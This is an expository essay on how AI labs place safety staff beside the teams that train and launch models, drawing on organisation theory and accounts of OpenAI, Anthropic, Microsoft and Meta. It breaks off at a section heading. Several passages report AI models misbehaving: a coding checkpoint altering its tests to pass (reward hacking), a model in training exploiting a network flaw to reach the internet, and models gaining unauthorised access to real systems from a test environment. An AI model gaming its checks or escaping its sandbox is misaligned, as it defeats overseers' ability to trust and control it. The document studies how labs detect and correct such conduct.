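# How AI labs organise safety staff alongside the teams that train and release models

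## Who decides and who checks when a model is built

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. A capability team of researchers and engineers trains the models and improves their abilities. A release team of product, engineering and executive staff decides when and how each model launches. Safety staff work alongside both teams, and their main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the lab's models. They include alignment researchers, who study whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended; evaluators, who test what it can do; and safeguards engineers, who build the filters and monitors around it.

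A lab can give safety staff their own department, place them inside research and product teams, assign each of them two managers, or set up an independent group with the power to stop work. The best arrangement depends largely on when safety findings come in and who controls the model at that point.

### From the training plan to a halt after launch

This section uses OpenAI as its running example because the company has published enough of its procedure. Its central document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so some details may have changed. Where no published rule exists, whoever holds the computing budget probably has control,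 but this is an inference, and other labs may divide control differently.

Before a training run starts, the leaders of the capability team plan the data, the amount of computing and the abilities they want the model to gain. The plan is still easy to change then, because no computing has been used. Alignment researchers and evaluators can contribute forecasts of the model's abilities. OpenAI has committed to starting work on safeguards once a system looks likely to cross a danger threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It also asks its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several functions, to recommend the longer-term investments that coming models will need. Neither arrangement gives safety staff control of the training plan.

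Training then begins with a long phase in which the model learns to predict text, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A faulty task or grader therefore teaches the model bad habits. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model earns its score in a way the designers did not intend. Research leaders control these training runs. Alignment researchers check the tasks and graders, security engineers harden the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model acts), and monitoring staff watch the model's behaviour inside it.

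OpenAI set out new rules for this stage in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation. It aspired to make this documentation a full safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about risk. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, describes the review. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the finished safety case, and the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The safety case also counts in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI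 was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. They apply only to RL training, not to deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.

Evaluators can test a model during training by using checkpoints, the copies saved partway through a run. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, the evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level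 also needs them during development, whatever the plans for release. An evaluation result may therefore delay a launch or stop training. The evaluators measure the model and the advisory group classifies it, but both depend on checkpoints and computing that the capability team will usually control.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab before or without public release, happens after evaluation or alongside it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of this stage appeared to be absent, and acknowledged a large gap in what outsiders know about it. The capability team is likely both to control access to the model and to be its keenest user, because a strong model speeds up the team's own research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories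 and internal infrastructure. The safety staff who matter most at this stage run live monitoring and build controls against data leaks and attempts to get round restrictions.

The published rules for internal use are less extensive than the rules for launch. OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to agents that it deploys only internally if they represent a substantial increase in capability, and it requires protection against misaligned behaviour when a model at the High level in cybersecurity goes into large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, allows approval of "continued development and internal use" where the remaining risk is acceptable, but the details of who decides are in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework. Stix and colleagues proposed two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment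 Overseeing Board, to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules on it.

Launch is the clearest example of a release gate, a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body approves it. Evaluators and safeguards engineers supply the evidence. At OpenAI, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the report and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group because it has no ability to "filibuster". An executive therefore has formal authority over a launch, meaning the recognised right to decide, though whoever has the information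 may hold the real authority.

Once a model is public, monitoring and incident-response staff take over. OpenAI expects to learn of problems from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and it has response teams to investigate and contain incidents. It can fast-track an urgent risk to its Safety Advisory Group, whose chair coordinates the immediate response with the company's leadership. The executive who approved the model's launch would presumably also decide whether to withdraw it, at a point when customers already depend on it.

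The halt that OpenAI has described most fully came earlier in a model's life. On 20 September 2026 a model in training exploited a flaw in a network configuration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. The company has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The system does not shorten the time a warning takes to reach someone with the authority to give that instruction.

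### Why safety work runs in a loop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's protections under research, internal deployment and external deployment, in that order. Much safety work does not run like the production line this order suggests, where safety staff inspect the product at each stage. An old distinction from organisation theory explains what difference this makes.

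In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson described three ways in which parts of an organisation depend on one another. In pooled interdependence, each part contributes separately to the whole and draws on common resources, as two branches of a bank do, and common rules are enough to coordinate them. In sequential interdependence, one part's output is another's input, as when one factory makes components and a second assembles them, and managers need a plan or a schedule to coordinate them. In reciprocal interdependence, each part's output is an input for the other. Thompson's example was an airline, where the maintenance unit supplies aircraft fit to fly and the operations unit sends back aircraft in need of maintenance. He argued that such units can coordinate only by mutual adjustment, which means passing new information back and forth while the work is going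 on. Mutual adjustment requires the most communication and decision-making, so organisations try to group reciprocally dependent people together first.

All three kinds occur in a lab. Evaluators working on two unrelated models share little more than a budget and a set of testing standards. The final test of a finished model is sequential, since the capability team hands the model to the evaluators, who test it while the release team waits for the result.

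Suppose an evaluator finds that a checkpoint cheats on programming tasks by altering the tests that check its code, and an alignment researcher traces this behaviour to a batch of training tasks whose grader rewarded it. The capability team repairs the grader and resumes the run, which produces a new checkpoint. The evaluators have to test again because the old results no longer describe the current model. They may also need a different test, because the model may have learned to pass the old one while still cheating. Nobody can predict how many rounds this will take, so the teams cannot rely on a schedule to coordinate their work.

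OpenAI's September guidelines, as The Indian Express summarised them, include cleaning up training data and tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. Under the guidelines, staff should also attack the sandboxes with checkpoints from current training runs and close the gaps they find. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that monitor models after release and pass what they learn to the safety teams upstream. A lab may also use an existing model to generate data or grade answers for the next one. IT之家 reported that OpenAI wants its training process to make every such downstream use of a misaligned model easy to find.

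Speed makes the adjustment harder. When OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that models were training at a much faster cadence and that release cycles had shortened. He concluded that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relayed a report in Wired. Thompson's account would predict this, because if three rounds of testing and repair have to fit into half the time, the staff must exchange the same information twice as fast.

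Safety staff may not all belong beside the capability team, because departments can differ sharply and still work well together. *Organization and Environment* (1967), by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School, compares ten firms that made plastics, packaged foods or containers. Lawrence and Lorsch measured how far managers in research, production and sales differed in their goals, their time horizons, their dealings with colleagues and the formality of their departments. They called these differences "differentiation" and the quality of collaboration between departments "integration". The more two departments differed, the more trouble they had working together. Yet the most successful plastics firms, which faced the fastest-changing markets and technology, had sharply different departments that collaborated well. They achieved this with staff whose whole job was to link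 departments, and with permanent teams drawn from several of them. The container firms faced a steadier market and managed with the ordinary chain of command.

The comparison between AI labs and ten industrial firms of the 1960s is an analogy from a small and distant sample, but a fairly close one. A capability team with a launch date plans in weeks, while an alignment researcher may spend years on a problem that no current model exhibits. Labs employ alignment researchers partly because of that difference, so a lab that removed it to make cooperation smoother might lose the long-term work it hired them to do. A lab that keeps the difference should expect to spend more on integrating the two groups.

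### Department, project structure and matrix

In a department structure, people work with others in their specialism and report up one line to its head. Evaluators, for example, form one group and take on models from each programme as they come. In a project structure, specialists belong to the team that builds one model or product and report to its leader. In a matrix, each person reports to two managers, one for the specialism and one for the project.

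The US General Services Administration's *AI Guide for Government* recommends something close to a project structure. It warns agencies against a central group of AI specialists who work for other offices on request, because lending specialists from a central pool weakens accountability to those offices. It recommends that specialists report to the leaders of the offices whose work they do, and that only tools, infrastructure and services such as legal and security support stay central. This advice concerns people who help an office reach its goals. Accountability to a programme's leader is a more doubtful benefit for evaluators, whose job includes telling the programme that its model is not ready.

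The structures are easiest to compare in a small invented lab. It has 12 safety specialists, with 3 each in alignment, evaluation, safeguards and monitoring. It also has 3 model programmes, which build a flagship model, a coding model and a small, cheap model. Each programme has 4 safety specialists, one from each specialism. One day the evaluator on the coding programme finds that a checkpoint has failed its evaluation by crossing a danger threshold.

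| | Department | Project structure | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Where the lines end | All 12 at the head of safety | 4 at each of 3 programme leaders | 12 at the head of safety, 4 at each programme leader |
| Who hears first | Head of safety | Leader of the coding programme | Both |
| Who depends on somebody else to pass the news on | Leader of the coding programme | Head of safety, if the lab has one, and the other two evaluators | The other two evaluators |

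In the department, the head of safety can ask the other two evaluators the same day whether the flagship and the small model fail in the same way, but the coding run continues until the news reaches its leader. In the project structure, the coding leader can change the run that afternoon, but can also decide that the result is a quirk of the test and tell nobody. Each specialism is also split three ways, and the three evaluators' lowest shared manager sits above all the programme leaders. In the matrix, both managers know the score but may read it differently. If the lab has not settled beforehand whose reading counts, the evaluator can be left with conflicting instructions. The 24 lines are a maximum, because a second manager with no say over pay, promotion or daily work may hear very little.

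The four specialisms have three people each, which makes 12 pairs of close colleagues. In the department, all 12 pairs share a manager, but no specialist shares one with the capability team engineers whose model he or she is checking. In the project structure, all 12 specialists share a manager with those engineers, but none of the pairs does. The matrix provides both sets of links but doubles the number of reporting lines.

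### Seats, reporting lines and the right to say no

Some safety staff are embedded, meaning that they are placed inside a capability or release team, whoever their formal manager is. The evaluator on the coding programme, for example, might sit among its engineers and still report to the head of safety. Where she sits affects what she overhears and, perhaps, how strongly she comes to identify with the lab, while her reporting line affects who sets her tasks and judges her work. Neither determines who may stop the coding model, which could be her manager, the programme's leader, the chief executive or a committee she has never met.

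Disputes about safety teams often confuse which team people work in with whom they report to. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had handed areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts and notes that nobody disputes that responsibility moved to people in existing teams. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the first is mainly about where staff work and the second about whom they ultimately report to.

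PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's July reorganisation put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, with Jain reporting to her as interim head of safety systems. The rules proposed in September for RL runs would give one veto to the head of safety and another to the head of research or a vice-president. If the July reporting line still held, the head of safety would be able to refuse a run while reporting to an executive who was also responsible for research. Having the veto does not guarantee that someone in that position would use it against their own manager.

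Some outside assessors work inside a lab but answer to other employers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements for staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on the company's own site and for disclosure of conflicts of interest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to the engineers responsible. The rights it lists are rights to look and to publish.

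## The case for a separate safety department

In a separate safety department, safety staff report to a head of safety, so no leader of a capability or release team has a direct say over their tasks, pay or promotion. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), critics of spreading safety staff across a company say that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for the work and a role in executive decisions.

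### What specialists gain from a department

Often only another specialist can tell whether a safety result is sound. When a model fails a test of whether it can help with a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have drawn it out. A colleague who recently made that mistake on another model is most likely to notice. A department puts such colleagues under one manager. In a project structure, an evaluator may work among engineers who have never designed a test for dangerous abilities.

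Some research also needs several safety specialisms at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out the plan of its Superalignment team, which was formed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then use large amounts of computing to run it on that problem. It first needed a way to train a model on tasks that people find hard to judge, with AI systems helping to assess other AI systems. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internals. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to check its methods caught the worst cases. The people who build detectors need those misaligned models for testing, and each detector failure affects which model their colleagues should build next. Thompson's argument for grouping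 reciprocally dependent people together therefore applies among safety staff too, and in this case it favours a department.

The argument about careers has a basis in economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them well, strong rewards for that task draw effort away from the other. One remedy is to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that the employer can reward each job differently. At an AI lab, anyone can see whether a model launched on time, but the quality of safety testing is harder to measure, because careful and careless testing look much alike when they find nothing, and a missed danger may not show for months. A programme leader who writes an evaluator's appraisal has a reason to favour the launch, whereas a head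 of safety can judge the quality of the testing.

This protection is only partial, because staff at AI labs often hold equity that gains value when products sell, no matter who appraises their work. The people who described OpenAI's safety work to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, vested equity or both.

A department also gives safety one spokesperson among the executives. In a lab with three model programmes and no head of safety, each programme leader would report their own safety problems alongside their own launch plans. A head of safety can rank the problems of all three programmes and point out that the same fault in two models probably comes from a training method they share.

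The head of a separate safety department can also refuse requests. A programme leader with a launch in six weeks will ask the nearest alignment researcher for help. These requests will usually be sensible, but a year of them can leave the researcher no time to study a question about models that do not exist yet. The Superalignment team had a four-year goal, far longer than any release cycle, and its researchers could hardly have kept to it while answering to someone with a launch date. The best plastics firms in Lawrence and Lorsch's study also kept departments with different time horizons.

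### How a warning travels up, across and down

Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, described the main drawback of separate departments in *Administration industrielle et générale* (1916). If two employees in different branches of a firm may communicate only through their superiors, a message has to go up one branch to the first manager they share and then down the other. The reply takes the same route back.

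Suppose the evaluator in the invented lab catches the coding model altering its tests. The engineer who can repair the grader reports to the coding programme's leader. The lowest manager above both the evaluator and the engineer is the chief research officer, so the warning must pass through four links: from the evaluator to the head of safety, to the chief research officer, to the programme leader, and to the engineer.

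The evaluator first has to decide whether she has something to report. The checkpoint cheated in 14 of 100 attempts with one prompt and in 3 of 100 with another, so she may run the test again before telling her manager, or put the result down to a fault in the test. A real problem can go unreported this way without anyone hiding it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the tasks and graders used in RL). Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

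If she does report it, the head of safety receives a summary. James March and Herbert Simon named this problem "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). People draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion, so the next person cannot easily judge how firm it is. The two rates of cheating become "the coding model sometimes cheats", which could describe a nuisance or an emergency. The head of safety also has other concerns to raise that week, and an executive will listen to only so many, so some weaker findings will have to wait.

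The chief research officer then weighs the warning against the launch date. The programme leader is probably in the same meeting, knows the model better than the head of safety does, and has a reason to call the problem minor. The meeting can easily end in a compromise, such as launching on time and fixing the grader afterwards. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, often had to settle disputes of this kind between safety-first researchers and a more eager commercial team, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

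If the chief research officer does order a repair, the engineer hears that the model must stop altering test files but gets little of the explanation. He adds a check for altered test files, and the grader still rewards every other way of passing the tests without solving the problem. The evaluator could have warned him about that, but nobody has put them in touch.

Each added link in a chain like this delays the warning and makes it less likely to arrive with its urgency intact. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each of the four links independently has a 90 per cent chance of preserving that urgency. The chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If each link takes a working day, the engineer hears on the fourth day. Sending one question back to the evaluator and getting her answer takes another eight working days, bringing the total to 12.

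Fayol's remedy, which he called a gangplank, was for superiors to let their subordinates in different departments deal with each other directly, as long as the subordinates report what they agree. A safety department can do the same, and the evaluator and the engineer could then read the transcripts together on the first afternoon. Disagreements would still take the long route, because an engineer can ignore a colleague from another department more easily than an order from the chief research officer. Slow escalation is therefore a serious objection only to a department that sends everything through its head.

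### Superalignment and the compute pledge

OpenAI announced Superalignment on 5 July 2023 under the unusually strong leadership of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division later that year with three teams: Superalignment, Preparedness, and Safety Systems, which worked on the safe deployment of models.

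OpenAI also publicly promised computing power, which alignment researchers need to train and study large models. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The amount was based on what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to the problem, which left open how much of the computing power belonged to the Superalignment team.

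The timing was unclear as well. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, the pledge could have meant 5 units a year for four years. It could also have meant 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team what schedule applied, or whether the company meant 20 per cent in every year.

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more capacity between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published research, including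 a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

OpenAI's repeated refusals to give the team more computing are better evidence of neglect than its failure to deliver the promised 20 per cent. The team lasted a little over ten months, and on the slowest schedule the pledge allowed, OpenAI would have owed it very little by then. But no reading of the pledge explains why leaders kept refusing when the team was so far below the promised total.

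In November 2023 Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work at the company. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Five of them said the team's access then got worse. Another disputed this account and said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

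Leike explained his resignation in posts on X on 17 May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that its research had become harder and harder to do. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

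OpenAI told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts to help the company reach its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company also said the change had begun "weeks ago", Axios reported. If so, the loss of both leaders that week did not start it. Altman conceded Leike's point that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded in a post signed by him and Altman that the company was willing to delay releases over safety.

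In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that after the Superalignment team closed, some of its members moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He also estimated that OpenAI had gone from about 30 to about 16 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most work. The estimate comes from one critic of the company and covers more than one team, so it cannot show how many people left because Superalignment closed.

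### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked mainly on policy and studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Its economists moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of the staff moved to other teams. Brundage said he was leaving partly because OpenAI tightly limited what he could publish and because he wanted more independence. OpenAI's spokesperson praised his plans but, in the statement Meyer quoted, gave no reason for closing the team.

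Brundage told colleagues that some of the projects would pass to Mission Alignment, a team that Altman had announced on 25 September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI later disbanded that team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the closure to TechCrunch on 11 February 2026 and attributed it to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company. A spokesperson said the staff would do similar work elsewhere.

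Mission Alignment may not have been a safety team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". According to Data Phoenix, however, OpenAI called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI. Gizmodo guessed that it was the successor to Superalignment, but a team of seven who explained the company's mission could hardly replace Superalignment's 25 technical researchers.

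Of the closed teams that commentators often list together, only Superalignment closely resembled the department that this argument defends. It had its own technical staff, a multi-year research programme and a leader near the top of the company. The closures of the smaller teams mostly show how quickly a lab can dissolve a named unit.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Two larger companies had already broken up teams that worked on present-day harms such as bias and misuse. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft then laid off the rest as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs. At the time of the reorganisation, a senior executive had told the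 team that more of its work would move into product teams, and that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

Members of the team had written a memo about the risks to artists from Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text. They suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Schiffer and Newton that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking these prompts. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo. Either way, the product staff could choose how much of the advice to use. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but closed the team that helped designers apply them.

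Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information reported. Most members joined the group that built generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development across the company. Earlier that year, Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before its projects could take effect.

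Google also reorganised its responsibility staff, and Axios noted that all these companies gave the same justification, that the work should take place throughout the company and not in a silo. A company that no longer wants to pay for safety work could say the same. Outsiders would need to know how many people still did the work a year later, and how much computing power they had, to tell whether a company had spread the work out or cut it.

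### Weak structure or weak backing

Separation itself causes some of the trouble in these cases. A department that takes no part in planning a model tends to receive it late. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to Meyer's sources. That may be enough time to find a fault, but it is hardly enough to repair and retest the model repeatedly. Executives who set a tight launch date would rush embedded evaluators too, but those evaluators could have started earlier.

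A separate department also depends on other teams for checkpoints and, as Superalignment did, for computing power. It then gives its results to teams that have their own deadlines and do not have to use them. An independent veto would let the department block a launch, but it would not require anyone to adopt a new training method.

An executive can close a separate safety department with one announcement, because its staff and budget are clearly defined. The Next Web, discussing OpenAI's Preparedness team, raised the further risk that a central group can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". The rest of the company may come to feel that safety is somebody else's job.

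The same borders help people outside the department, however. The Next Web also pointed out that regulators, reporters and staff could hold a named team to account for its decisions. The dispute over whether Preparedness still existed arose only after its work had moved into other teams. Separate departments may look more fragile than other arrangements partly because their failures are easier to see. The closure of a department makes news, but a product team can lose its only two safety engineers without anyone outside noticing.

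Defenders of the department reply that these failures came from weak support by senior leaders. OpenAI's leaders refused the requests for computing power, and a different structure would not have changed their minds. If Superalignment's researchers had sat in product teams, they would have had to ask programme leaders to pay for research with no use in the next model, and those leaders would probably have refused sooner. On this view, a safety department can work, but like any other arrangement it needs leaders who care about safety.

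The lesson of Superalignment depends on when the shortage began. If it began after November 2023, the case mainly shows what happens when a department's sponsor falls out with the chief executive. If it began at once, as one of Kahn's sources said, the department was short even with a co-founder at its head, and a more powerful leader would hardly have helped. Five sources said that access worsened, which could be true even if it was already poor.

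The reply is persuasive about Superalignment's computing but too strong as a general rule, because structures differ in how much support they need. A department whose budget comes up for review every quarter needs its leaders' support each time. It also depends heavily on one person, whom executives can reassign. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the Preparedness team, to another role in research (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Two years later the company merged safety and research as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

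Anthropic supplied the best recent evidence of what a chain of command can do when it has strong support. In early April 2026 its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The security team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that existing monitoring could not handle.

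Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pretraining (the text-prediction phase) or RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Fortune (2026) reported the same number of engineers, also relying on the company's account.

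A move of this size within a few months would be hard to arrange by negotiating separately with each product leader. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly says that many of the company's safety goals need large efforts across different departments. A head of safety with 12 specialists cannot carry out such an effort alone, but can tell the executives that it is necessary and help to direct it. The move of the 150 engineers is better evidence for central command than for a separate department, because most of them came from outside the safety staff and were due to go back.

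Anthropic quickly moved people to work on the dangers its security team had identified, but acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a third party's test environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

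## The case for placing safety staff inside research and product teams

A lab can instead embed safety staff in the teams that train or launch its models, where they report either to their own head of safety or to the project's leader. The argument for this is that training determines much of a model's behaviour. By the time a finished model reaches a separate department, the people who know how to change its behaviour have missed their best chance to do so.

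### What a lab settles during training

A lab has to filter training data before it trains a model, so it cannot add this protection at launch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material useful for making biological weapons from a body of text, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach the models that material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it, and did more than ten times better than models protected only after pretraining. Filtering did not measurably harm their unrelated abilities. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation, so a lab would need other protections too.

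An earlier OpenAI safety update listed the safety of pretraining data among the company's measures. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of RL runs on its most capable models. These techniques include improving the models that score behaviour, training models to be honest about what they have done, and discouraging them from exploiting graders.

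This kind of work needs facts that two teams hold separately. Suppose the coding model in the invented lab earns 1 point when its code passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 40 per cent of the time, and attempts that alter the tests always pass. An alignment researcher adds a detector that catches half of the cheating and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest attempts, and each flag deducts 2 points. Cheating now averages 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 points and honest work averages 0.4 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so training favours honest work.

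A week later the capability team adds harder tasks, on which the model succeeds honestly only 15 per cent of the time. Honest work on those tasks scores an average of 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05 points, while cheating still scores 0. Training with the penalty now favours cheating, even though nobody has changed the detector. The alignment researcher knows the detector's error rates, but the capability team knows the success rate and when the harder tasks will be added. A researcher who attends the planning meeting can adjust the penalty before then, instead of finding out about the tasks from an evaluation report when the model has already learned to cheat.

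The argument for embedding safety staff applies to only some safety work. OpenAI's August statement groups its safeguards into monitoring, alignment and security, and only alignment changes the model. Monitoring staff and security engineers need to know what the capability team is running, but they can do much of their work without taking part in training.

### What nearness adds

When the evaluator worked in the safety department, the warning about the coding model had to pass through four links to reach the engineer who could repair the grader. If the evaluator and the engineer both report to the coding programme's leader, it passes through two. Assuming the same invented 90 per cent chance that each link preserves the warning's urgency, the chance that the engineer receives it as urgent rises from about 66 to 81 per cent. The warning arrives on the second day, and a question and answer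 take four more days instead of eight.

Direct contact between departments would be faster still, but people have to know that there is something to ask. Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977) that the chance of two engineers discussing technical matters at least once a week fell steeply as the distance between their desks grew, and had almost levelled out by about 30 metres. His data predate email and chat, but he and the architect Gunter Henn later argued in *The Organization and Architecture of Innovation* (2007) that the colleagues people see most often are also the ones they phone and email most often. An evaluator who sits with the coding team may hear over lunch that somebody plans to change a grader, news too minor for anyone to report to another department.

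Familiarity also affects how engineers respond to warnings. An engineer who gets a warning from a stranger has to decide whether it deserves a day's work. He is more likely to spend the day on it if he knows that the evaluator's last three warnings were sound and that the evaluator understands why he built the grader as he did. He may also tell her about a shortcut that he would leave out of a formal review. The same familiarity could make her too ready to accept his reassurances, a drawback to weigh against the better information she gets.

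OpenAI's procedure for its most serious alerts relies on some of this joint knowledge. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. To do that, they need someone who knows what the run was supposed to be doing, usually someone in research. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described a similar change, mainly in cybersecurity, that required "teams working together very tightly in a loop". He also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck in development. If he is right, capability teams have their own reason to want safety specialists close by.

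Faults are also easier to fix when they are found early. A team that notices a faulty grader on the second day of a 40-day run may lose two days of computing. If it doesn't find the fault until launch testing, it may have to choose between repeating most of the run and covering the problem with a filter.

### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

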